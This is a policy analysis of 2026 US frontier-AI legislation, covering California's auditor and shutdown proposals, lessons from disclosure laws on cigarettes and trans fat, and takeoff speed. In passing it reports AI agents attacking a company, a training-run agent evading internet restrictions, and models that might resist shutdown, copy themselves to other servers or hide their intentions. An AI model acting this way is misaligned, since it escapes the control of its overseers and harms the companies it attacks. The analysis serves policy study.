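On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluation. SB 813 directs a state agency to certify independent organizations that can assess AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, gives the deadline as January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers.

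Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the law does not require audits. The two laws could still make a later audit mandate more practical, because the state would already have a list of approved evaluators, which would help with the shortage of auditors.

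### Proposals for 2027

On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that go much further than anything he has signed. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input.

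A shutdown order would stay in force while the developer challenged it in court, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The developer would be first in line to contain a problem, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act. Independent experts would regularly test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model could resist them or copy itself to other servers.

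These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with the Legislature to turn them into law, according to Al Bayan.

State Senator Josh Becker has separately proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act for California. It would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amounts and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). A spending requirement is binding, but a company could meet it and still release a dangerous model. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, and Keith reports that legislators are considering mandatory audits.

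The table shows what each measure requires. The last column has a clear "yes" only for bills that a governor vetoed or rewrote and for recommendations that nobody has enacted yet.

| Measure | Disclosure | Audit | Binding safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Yes | Yearly | Yes: reasonable care, release ban |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Yes | No | No |
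| New York RAISE Act, as first signed (December 2025) | Yes | Sources disagree | Yes: release ban |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | Yes | No | No |
| Utah HB 286 (died 2026) | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No new duty to publish | Approves auditors, requires no audit | No |
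| Becker's California proposal (October 2026) | Yes | Yes | Minimum share of research on safety |
| Newsom's recommendations (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes: safety standards, shutdown orders |

### What has stopped states so far

Governors have been the main obstacle. Newsom and Hochul are Democrats with Democratic legislatures, so party control alone did not produce a binding duty. The November elections therefore matter less than they first appear to. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more states. The new officials could pass more laws like Illinois's, but many of them campaigned on data centers and surveillance, which are different issues from catastrophic risk. The change from Newsom to Becerra probably matters more than all six, because California's Legislature has already shown that it will pass a binding duty.

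Industry lobbying has affected the content of state laws more than whether they pass. Lobbyists have mostly pushed for laws that match one another, and New York met that demand by dropping its ban. But matching laws can also become stricter together. Illinois took most of California's text and added an audit requirement, which other states could now copy.

Legislators can also use disclosure to reduce a developer's other obligations. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report.

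President Trump's threats of lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act, which IAPP calls the first major state AI law to pass after his executive order. They did not stop Illinois either, but the White House did help stop Utah's bill, which required far less of developers than Illinois's. Three cases are too few to be sure, but federal pressure seems to work best on legislators of the president's own party. Even there it has limits, since Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill, went on to beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

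### What has changed in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 gave state officials a concrete reason to act. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, when the danger was largely hypothetical. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, his own experts recommended a shutdown power.

OpenAI has also changed its position. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acts, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. It endorsed four California bills, and NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had previously lobbied against some of them.

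However, none of the four bills would have made OpenAI keep the catastrophic risk from its frontier models below a set level. Two were SB 813 and AB 1405, and the others concerned companion chatbots for children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. According to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026), OpenAI's president also helps fund a political group that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. In August, the company asked for a duty to monitor models during testing, which is better evidence that it would accept a binding rule. A bill limited to monitoring and containment might therefore pass with OpenAI's support, while a release ban would probably meet much more resistance.

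### Why one large state could be enough

Frontier developers sell much the same models nationwide, so they often find it easier to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to make a separate version for that state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard in practice. California also has an advantage because many major AI companies are headquartered there (Fortune, 2025). A company could stop selling a model to Californians, but moving its offices and researchers would be much harder.

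The Constitution gives states considerable room to impose binding safety duties. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. California could make a similar argument for a ban on selling access to an unsafe AI model.

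A state has less power over what a company does internally outside its borders. Cooley notes that the RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, release or operate at least partly in New York, and that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. A developer that trained and tested a model in Texas could argue that California had no authority over it until Californians could use the model. This matters because the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. Courts could also block a state duty that conflicted with federal law, and SB 1047 itself exempted products under federal contracts whose terms strictly conflicted with it.

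A shutdown order also has a practical limit. According to Al Bayan, California's November recommendations acknowledge that a model already running on independent servers outside the developer's control would be hard to disable. An order would work best on models the developer still hosts.

States also lack technical staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. That is nearly two-thirds of the $618,000 a year that California's proposed budget gives its Office of Emergency Services to handle SB 53. If the agency had to pay for that access, it could afford only one such investigation a year, with little left for its two staff.

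A shortage of money is easier for states to fix than a shortage of experts. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and California could do the same. Hiring people who can judge whether a model is safe enough to keep running would take longer, and each state would compete for them with the federal government and the developers. Keith reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

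### The odds by the end of 2029

The estimate in this section is a judgement of how likely it is that California, New York or Illinois will enact a binding safety duty by the end of 2029, assuming Congress leaves states free to act. A duty of reasonable care, a release ban, a required safety standard or a power to halt a model would count, but another disclosure or audit law would not.

California's Legislature has passed such a duty before, with less provocation, and has three more yearly sessions to try again. But it also narrowed SB 53 and an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a state commission to set safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. A 75 percent chance that it passes another binding duty seems reasonable. Becerra has said he wants to turn the recommendations into law, but both governors who have faced this choice removed the duty, so the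 chance that he signs one might be 70 percent. Multiplying the two gives California about a 53 percent chance of enacting a duty. If California fails, there might be a 20 percent chance that New York or Illinois succeeds, which brings the chance that at least one of the three states enacts a duty to about 62 percent.

None of these inputs is precise, so a fair range for the probability that states would pass binding safety duties is 50 to 70 percent. Most of that probability reflects narrower measures, such as an emergency shutdown power or a duty to monitor and contain models during testing. The probability of a general ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk seems closer to 15 to 30 percent.

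The chance that a duty is in force by the end of 2029 is lower, perhaps 35 to 55 percent. Illinois gave developers almost 18 months before its first audits, and a federal lawsuit could delay a stricter law for longer. The first good test will be the bill Becerra supports in 2027. The odds of enactment should rise above this range if the bill includes the shutdown power, and fall below half if he settles for faster incident reports and more audits.

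## Does disclosure lead to stronger rules or take their place?

Much of the value of a disclosure-only law depends on what lawmakers do after passing it. Even a weak law could reduce risk considerably if incident notices and model reports led lawmakers to add binding duties, but the same law could leave people less safe than no law if lawmakers decided that the problem was solved.

Supporters expect disclosure to lead to stronger rules. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes SB 53's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Suppose a state office received 40 incident notices in a year, 30 of them about agents escaping from a test environment. Its staff would learn which precautions had failed and could propose a rule, and legislators could use the numbers to argue for it. If the public heard about the escapes, voters might demand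 a rule too.

Critics reply that passing a law uses up public attention and political favors. Legislators can then tell voters they have dealt with AI risk and move on. Companies that find the law acceptable will also defend it against anything stricter.

Both accounts are plausible, and the history of American disclosure laws includes examples of each.

### The cigarette label

In January 1964, an expert committee advising the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded with a rule that would require every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose, from January 1965, that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states, including New York, also moved to regulate labels or advertising.

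Congress asked the FTC to wait, and in July 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The Act required packs to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which did not mention cancer or death. It barred state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, from requiring any in advertisements.

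The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) reports that observers at the time thought the tobacco companies had accepted the label in exchange for a halt to regulation. The CDC reports that Luther Terry, the Surgeon General in 1964, later called the act a "hoax on the American people".

The act did some of what supporters of disclosure hope for. It required yearly reports to Congress on the health effects of smoking, and the Public Health Service set up an office that helped write them. Friedman quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who calls the rules "very weak" but credits them with showing that the political system could regulate a powerful industry.

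The 1969 expiry date also made Congress return to the subject. As the date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, federal broadcasting regulators proposed to ban cigarette commercials, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print and on the air. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which required a new label saying that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials from television and radio starting in 1971.

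In return, states lost the power to impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. This time the law set no expiry date, and Congress did not repeal the restriction until 2009. Congress restricted the FTC only until July 1971, and in 1972 the agency extended the warning to print advertisements without another act of Congress. The June 2026 draft of the House AI bill would also have preempted state laws for only three years. An expiry date like that forces a new negotiation, but the new negotiation over cigarettes left states unable to regulate the advertising for another 40 years.

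Even the ban on cigarette commercials had a drawback, because it also ended broadcasters' duty to air anti-smoking messages. Since 1967, regulators had required broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements to give these messages free time, and the three big networks aired 1,300 of them in 1968. Yearly consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per person in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, and the U.S. Surgeon General thinks the messages may have contributed. After the ban, consumption rose again for a time.

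### How the label reached the courts

The wording of the 1969 act also mattered in lawsuits. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette companies, and a jury awarded her husband $400,000. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the labelling acts blocked such claims.

The Court held that the 1965 act did not block lawsuits, because it prevented only legislatures and agencies from requiring a "statement". But under the main opinion, the phrase "requirement or prohibition" in the 1969 act included duties that judges enforce by awarding damages. Smokers could therefore no longer argue that a company's advertising after 1969 should have carried a stronger warning. They could still sue over fraud, conspiracy or a broken promise. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*,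 add that the labels gave the companies an important defense in court.

A federal AI law that barred states from imposing "requirements" on developers might have a similar effect on negligence claims. The FRONTIER Act's exception for generally applicable laws would probably prevent that, but a disclosure-only law might not include such an exception. Claims based on a developer's own promises would have a better chance of surviving. Under the main opinion in *Cipollone*, the duty to keep a voluntary promise comes from the company that made it, not from the state. But a developer could reply that it published its safety framework only because the law required it.

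Congress could also have given a federal agency the power to regulate cigarettes themselves. In 1964 and 1965, federal health officials rejected proposals to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that power, calling them impractical. The FDA claimed the power in 1996 and issued rules to keep cigarettes away from children, including bans on most vending machines and on billboards near playgrounds. The Supreme Court struck the rules down in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

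The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco partly because Congress had passed its own tobacco laws since creating the FDA's powers. These included the laws on warning labels, according to the case summary by Tobacco Control Laws. The label had therefore become part of the legal argument against stronger regulation. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 44 years after the first labelling act. A disclosure-only AI law could avoid this problem by stating that it leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

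### Where states stayed free

Preemption did not stop all progress against smoking. Consumption fell from about 4,400 cigarettes per person in the early 1960s to about 1,200 in 2012. States could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking in workplaces, because the labelling acts did not cover either. Glantz and colleagues report that states also introduced fire-safety standards for cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action. They could do this only because Congress had not preempted state rules on cigarette design.

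States also helped bring about federal warnings on chewing tobacco and snuff. Massachusetts passed a warning law in 1985, and by January 1986, 26 states had done the same. *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* describes how this pressed Congress to act and led the industry to negotiate a federal warning that would replace the states' warnings. Many of the state warnings mentioned addiction, but the federal ones that replaced them did not. This time, Congress did not restrict lawsuits over these products.

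These cases suggest that industries often accept federal disclosure because they fear what states will do. That fear helps a disclosure law pass, but a law that preempts the states also removes the pressure that could produce the next law.

### Vermont's food label

The same thing happened more quickly with genetically modified food. Vermont's law requiring manufacturers to label it took effect on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later, President Obama signed the federal *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), which displaced Vermont's law. Laws in Alaska, Connecticut and Maine, which had not yet taken effect, also became moot, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Obama Signs GMO Labeling Bill into Law*.

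The preemption clause in S. 764 clearly covered existing state laws as well as new ones. No state could establish or "continue in effect" a disclosure requirement that was not identical to the federal one, as quoted in the National Law Review's *President Obama Signs S. 764 Law Preempting Vermont GE Labeling Law*. The FRONTIER Act's phrase about "new" obligations is less clear about laws already in force.

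Vermont stopped enforcing its law immediately, but the Department of Agriculture had two years to write the federal rules. It finished them in December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. For more than five years, neither Vermont nor the federal government required a label. Khan fears a similar gap if Congress overrides state AI laws before the federal system is ready.

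No stricter federal rule has followed the label. This is only weak evidence for the critics' view, because scientific reviews have not found that approved genetically modified foods are more dangerous than other foods, so a disclosure law could not be expected to lead to a ban.

### Trans fat and securities

Trans fat is the best example of disclosure leading to a binding rule. Most of it came from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers added to food to extend its shelf life. By the 1990s, studies had linked trans fat to heart disease. In 2003 the FDA required packaged foods to list their trans fat content starting in January 2006.

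Many companies changed their recipes to avoid listing a high amount of trans fat on the label. The FDA estimated that Americans' average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. In 2015 the agency decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognized as safe, and gave most manufacturers until June 2018 to stop using them. It already had power over food additives, so it didn't need a vote in Congress.

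New York City decided in 2006 to ban most trans fat from restaurants, and California passed a statewide restaurant ban in 2008. A 1990 federal law had stopped states from requiring different nutrition labels on most packaged food, but it did not stop them from banning an ingredient in restaurants. A federal law that limits the disclosures states can require can therefore coexist with stronger state rules, provided that it covers only disclosure.

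However, companies had affordable substitutes for trans fat. Most had already switched by the time the FDA banned it, and they had little reason to resist. Some AI precautions may be just as easy to adopt, but delaying a profitable model by six months would be harder.

Securities law has also grown stricter over time. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to disclose their finances, but it left state securities laws in place. Many states went beyond disclosure and could block a sale they considered unfair or too risky. In 1980, for example, Massachusetts kept ordinary investors from buying shares in Apple's first public offering. Apple later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so leaving states free to be stricter can also make investors miss large gains.

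Congress did not displace state reviews of nationally traded shares until 1996, and it left states the power to prosecute fraud. By then, federal law had grown well beyond the original disclosures. Congress had created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 and imposed binding rules on investment funds in 1940. But federal securities law was never disclosure-only in the sense used here, because from the beginning it required independent accountants to certify companies' financial statements.

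### Why some disclosure laws grew stronger

| Disclosure law | States displaced | Agency could tighten rules without Congress | Evidence of harm | Stronger federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette labels (1965, 1969) | On labels and advertising | Only on advertising, after 1971 | Strong before the law | Ban on commercials in 1971, FDA authority in 2009 |
| Bioengineered food (2016) | On disclosure | Only on disclosure | None established | None |
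| Trans fat (2003) | On packaged-food labels only | Yes | Strong before the rule | Ban decided in 2015 |
| Securities (1933) | Partly, from 1996 | Yes, from 1934 | Frauds and market crashes | Fund rules in 1940, auditor oversight in 2002 |

An agency's power to act seems to have mattered most. The evidence against cigarettes was at least as strong as the evidence against trans fat, but the FDA could ban only trans fat. The FTC's move in 1972 also supports this, since it came soon after Congress allowed it. The disclosures supplied little of the evidence. Medical researchers showed that cigarettes and trans fat were deadly, while the trans fat labels showed that companies could do without trans fat.

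Four cases can't settle the question, especially since the industries differed so much in wealth and influence. Preemption can also help when the federal rule is strong. *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* cites the 1990 ban on smoking on nearly all domestic flights, which replaced a mix of state restrictions. But that was a binding rule, and Congress later extended it to all flights.

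A federal copy of SB 53 would give an agency little power to change the rules, because SB 53 lets officials recommend new definitions but leaves the Legislature to adopt them. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers the law covers and what they must report. Those powers would only improve disclosure. To go beyond disclosure, as the FDA did with trans fat, the agency would also need authority over the models themselves.

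AI disclosures could provide more new evidence of danger than tobacco disclosures did. Outside researchers could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help, but only developers can see most of what their models do during internal tests. Incident notices might therefore reveal dangers that outsiders could not find themselves, if the law defined incidents broadly enough.

### What the AI laws since 2024 suggest

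State AI laws have become stricter since California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Illinois added an audit requirement nine months later. Newsom remained interested in regulating AI after signing SB 53, which he had said "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. His recommendations of November 2026 include a shutdown power.

In both California and New York, disclosure began as a substitute for a stronger rule. The legislatures first passed binding duties, and the governors replaced them with disclosure. Disclosure may still turn out to be a first step toward stronger rules in California, but no binding duty has followed it yet.

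SB 53's disclosures also do not seem to have caused the recent progress. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack became public without an incident notice. SB 53 probably helped more by giving other states a text to copy and extend. Illinois legislators could debate one new requirement, audits, instead of writing a whole law from scratch. Enforcing SB 53 has also given California officials a reason to hire people who understand AI.

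A federal ceiling could stop this process even if it covered only disclosure and audits. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would have prevented Illinois from adding its audit requirement, and it would prevent other states from copying it. A broader clause would also prevent states from adding binding duties. Developers would then have less reason to support a stronger federal law, because they would no longer face the threat of fifty different state laws. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states should keep their full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong framework.

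Congress could still strengthen its own law, but its record on cigarettes suggests a long wait. After requiring a warning in 1965, it rewrote the warning in 1969, 1984 and 2009, an average of once every 15 years. It can move faster after a scandal. After accounting frauds helped bring down Enron and WorldCom, it created a new body to oversee auditors in 2002, six years after displacing much of state securities regulation.

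## How does the answer change with the speed of AI progress and with early accidents?

A law about AI models can become outdated much sooner than a law about cigarettes, because the models change within months. When Congress rewrote the cigarette warning in 1984, cigarettes were much the same product as in 1969.

How much disclosure rules help depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, while a fast one might last only months. Disclosure works by getting other people to react, and they need time to read a report, understand it and persuade someone with power to act. They can finish fewer of these steps in a faster takeoff.

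### How fast could AI improve?

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its own tests become unreliable beyond that length.

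Estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months, which means it grows eightfold each year. Starting from 16 hours, models would be able to do tasks of 128 hours (about three weeks of full-time work) after one year and 1,024 hours (about six months) after two.

The estimated speed of AI progress depends heavily on which years the estimate covers. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the length of tasks AI models can do has doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. The first rate means 17-fold growth in a year, and the second means less than fourfold. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

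Forecasters disagree even more about what comes next. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon advance itself without human involvement, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human help at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation to arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

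These forecasts are about different events, since an AI system could design its successor without being able to do every office job. Both sources also have weaknesses. Clark's company sells the technology he makes predictions about, and the institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

Neither forecast gives a takeoff speed. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think recursive self-improvement will cause it, because each generation of AI would speed up the research that produces the next. Sceptics reply that research also needs computing power, slow experiments and good judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) offers some support for the sceptics. In two case studies, AI agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied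 the questions rejected both results. These two cases cannot show how next year's models will do.

### How long disclosure takes

The table lists the main delays under SB 53 and how much the time horizon would grow during each, if it doubles every four months.

| Step | Time it can take | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends the state an incident notice | 15 days after discovery | 9% |
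| Developer publishes a change to its framework | 30 days | 19% |
| Developer's directors hear of an employee's anonymous warning | 3 months | 68% |
| Developer sends the state a summary of internal-use risks | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | 68% |
| State reports yearly incident totals to legislators | 1 year | 8-fold |
| Legislators pass a new law and it takes effect | 1 to 2 years | 8-fold to 64-fold |

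The delays also add up. California's first yearly incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a developer discovered a reportable incident the next day, the Office of Emergency Services would get the notice by 17 January, but the incident would not appear in the yearly totals until January 2028. If legislators responded with a bill that summer, it would normally take effect in January 2029, two years after the incident. By then models could be doing six-month tasks instead of two-day ones.

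The Office could save most of the first year by sending legislators the notice itself, which SB 53 allows. The last year is harder to shorten, because legislators have to draft, debate and pass a bill.

### Nearly five years for a reporting rule

Federal reporting rules can take much longer. On 15 March 2022, President Biden signed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power plants and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks. The law gave the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, two years to propose detailed rules and another 18 months to finish them, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

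CISA published its proposal in April 2024, only slightly late. Companies then objected to the number of businesses it covered, the cost, and the overlap with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its 2025 deadline and a later target of September 2026, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The law's requirement that companies report attacks within 72 hours will then have taken nearly five years to start.

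A disclosure-only AI law could avoid this delay if Congress wrote the definitions into the statute. California did that in SB 53, which took effect three months after Newsom signed it. But definitions in a statute are harder to correct, as California found when its definition of an incident didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could reduce the problem by writing definitions that apply immediately and letting an agency revise them.

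A slow start to federal rules is more dangerous if they preempt state laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

### A takeoff inside the company

A fast takeoff would probably begin with models that the public cannot use. A model good at AI research is valuable to its developer before release, and the developer may want to keep it from rivals. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, notes that the largest laboratories' most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. It adds that no federal agency had advance visibility into the July attack.

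Public model reports contain the least information about this period. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a model report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore use a model for a year to design its successors without publishing a report on it.

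SB 53 does cover internal use in other ways. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model gets around oversight. Their confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services also cover internal use, but a three-month takeoff could begin just after one summary and end before the next.

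Some proposals would tie disclosure to events instead of the calendar. In October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, published TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They proposed that developers:

- tell the public when they first see a major new capability, even in a model they are still developing;
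- publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow;
- publish their arguments that their models are safe;
- protect whistleblowers.

The first proposal matters most in a fast takeoff, because it would require developers to disclose a major capability when it appears rather than when they release a product. Its weakness is that the developer still has to notice the capability and decide that it is major. SB 53 includes a version of the fourth proposal but has no equivalent of the first.

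If AI progress were fast enough, even prompt reports would come too late. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a proposal that would accompany a US-China agreement on AI safety, raises the questions of who should have real-time access to data centers, who should know about current experiments and training runs, and after how long a delay. An inspector watching a training run could learn of a problem the same day. Such access would go well beyond disclosure-only rules, because the inspector would not have to rely on the developer's account.

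Fast progress is also an argument for transparency. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports a fear that companies won't have time to prepare suitable safeguards, and suggests that transparency may be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies are responding adequately. Congress could get reports from developers much sooner than it could build a competent inspection agency, which would matter if it had only six months. But officials who learned that a developer had no adequate safeguards would still need a legal way to stop it.

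### How much AI research does AI do?

The most useful early sign of a takeoff may be how much of a developer's research its models are doing. Anthropic published an index of this in September 2026 and reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

Outsiders would want to follow this number because a published index could give some warning before research speeds up sharply. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest. With a 26 percent share, research would take 74 percent of the time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, at 90 percent ten times, and at 99 percent 100 times. Most of the acceleration comes as AI's share approaches 100 percent. But Anthropic's figure took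 only six months to reach 26 percent, so the warning might be short.

Even when an AI system leads a research project, the work takes time and the experiments need computing power. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, and no outsider has an independent count. OpenAI used a different measure when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Because each company defined its own measure, readers cannot tell which is further along.

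A law could require figures that outsiders can compare. In late August, Reps. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven research, including how much work AI does without human review and how the developer estimated it. The power applies to voluntary testing agreements between developers and the government, so a company with something to hide could decline to sign one.

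Rep. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would go further by adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. An auditor could check how Anthropic calculated its 26 percent figure. Without the full text, however, we can't tell how often developers would have to report or what would happen if an auditor found that the pace was dangerous. Senator Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) has proposed that developers promptly report unsafe recursive self-improvement, losses of control, and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

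Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement, but this is less of an obstacle to disclosure than to a legal limit. Developers could report simpler facts now, such as how much computing power their AI agents use for research and what share of the code they use has had no human review. Even imperfect figures would show a trend if each developer calculated them the same way every month.

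The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to meet.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a visible AI accident or attack, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. It can persuade people who ignored years of reports.

Disclosure can make warning shots more useful by revealing near misses that would otherwise stay inside a company and by helping people interpret accidents they already know about. If a model breaks into another company's computers, for example, a published framework lets readers check whether the model's developer had promised to prevent that. One disclosure can also prompt others, as when Anthropic searched its old test logs after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face.

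But warning shots can mislead. A developer can fix the flaw behind a small accident, and everyone may relax while the underlying problem gets worse. A model that can hide its intentions might cause no small accidents before a large one. A faster takeoff also leaves less time for a small accident to come first.

### What the 2026 attack set in motion

The companies reacted within weeks. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

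A company can stop its own training in a day, but it also decides when to start again. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported.

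The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to attribute to the attack. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

The incidents clearly influenced new bills in Congress. Whitesides's office cites the July attack as a reason for the monitoring bill and calls the bill a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. In that statement, also from July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Other proposals would let people sue over hacking by AI agents or require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus to help Congress understand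 and respond to AI incidents quickly.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, which would give government more time to prepare. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Given how long CISA took over its reporting rule, that pause could last for years. Developers would strongly resist it for that reason, and a pause in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

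None of these bills has become law. Trahan had hoped for action in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). She and Obernolte turned part of their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress, but drafting a bill is much easier than passing one. By 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas of an AI safety law or on whether it should preempt state laws, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). That was almost five months after the attack, long enough for the time horizon to double at the four-month rate. President Trump's main response was the voluntary accord he signed with the companies.

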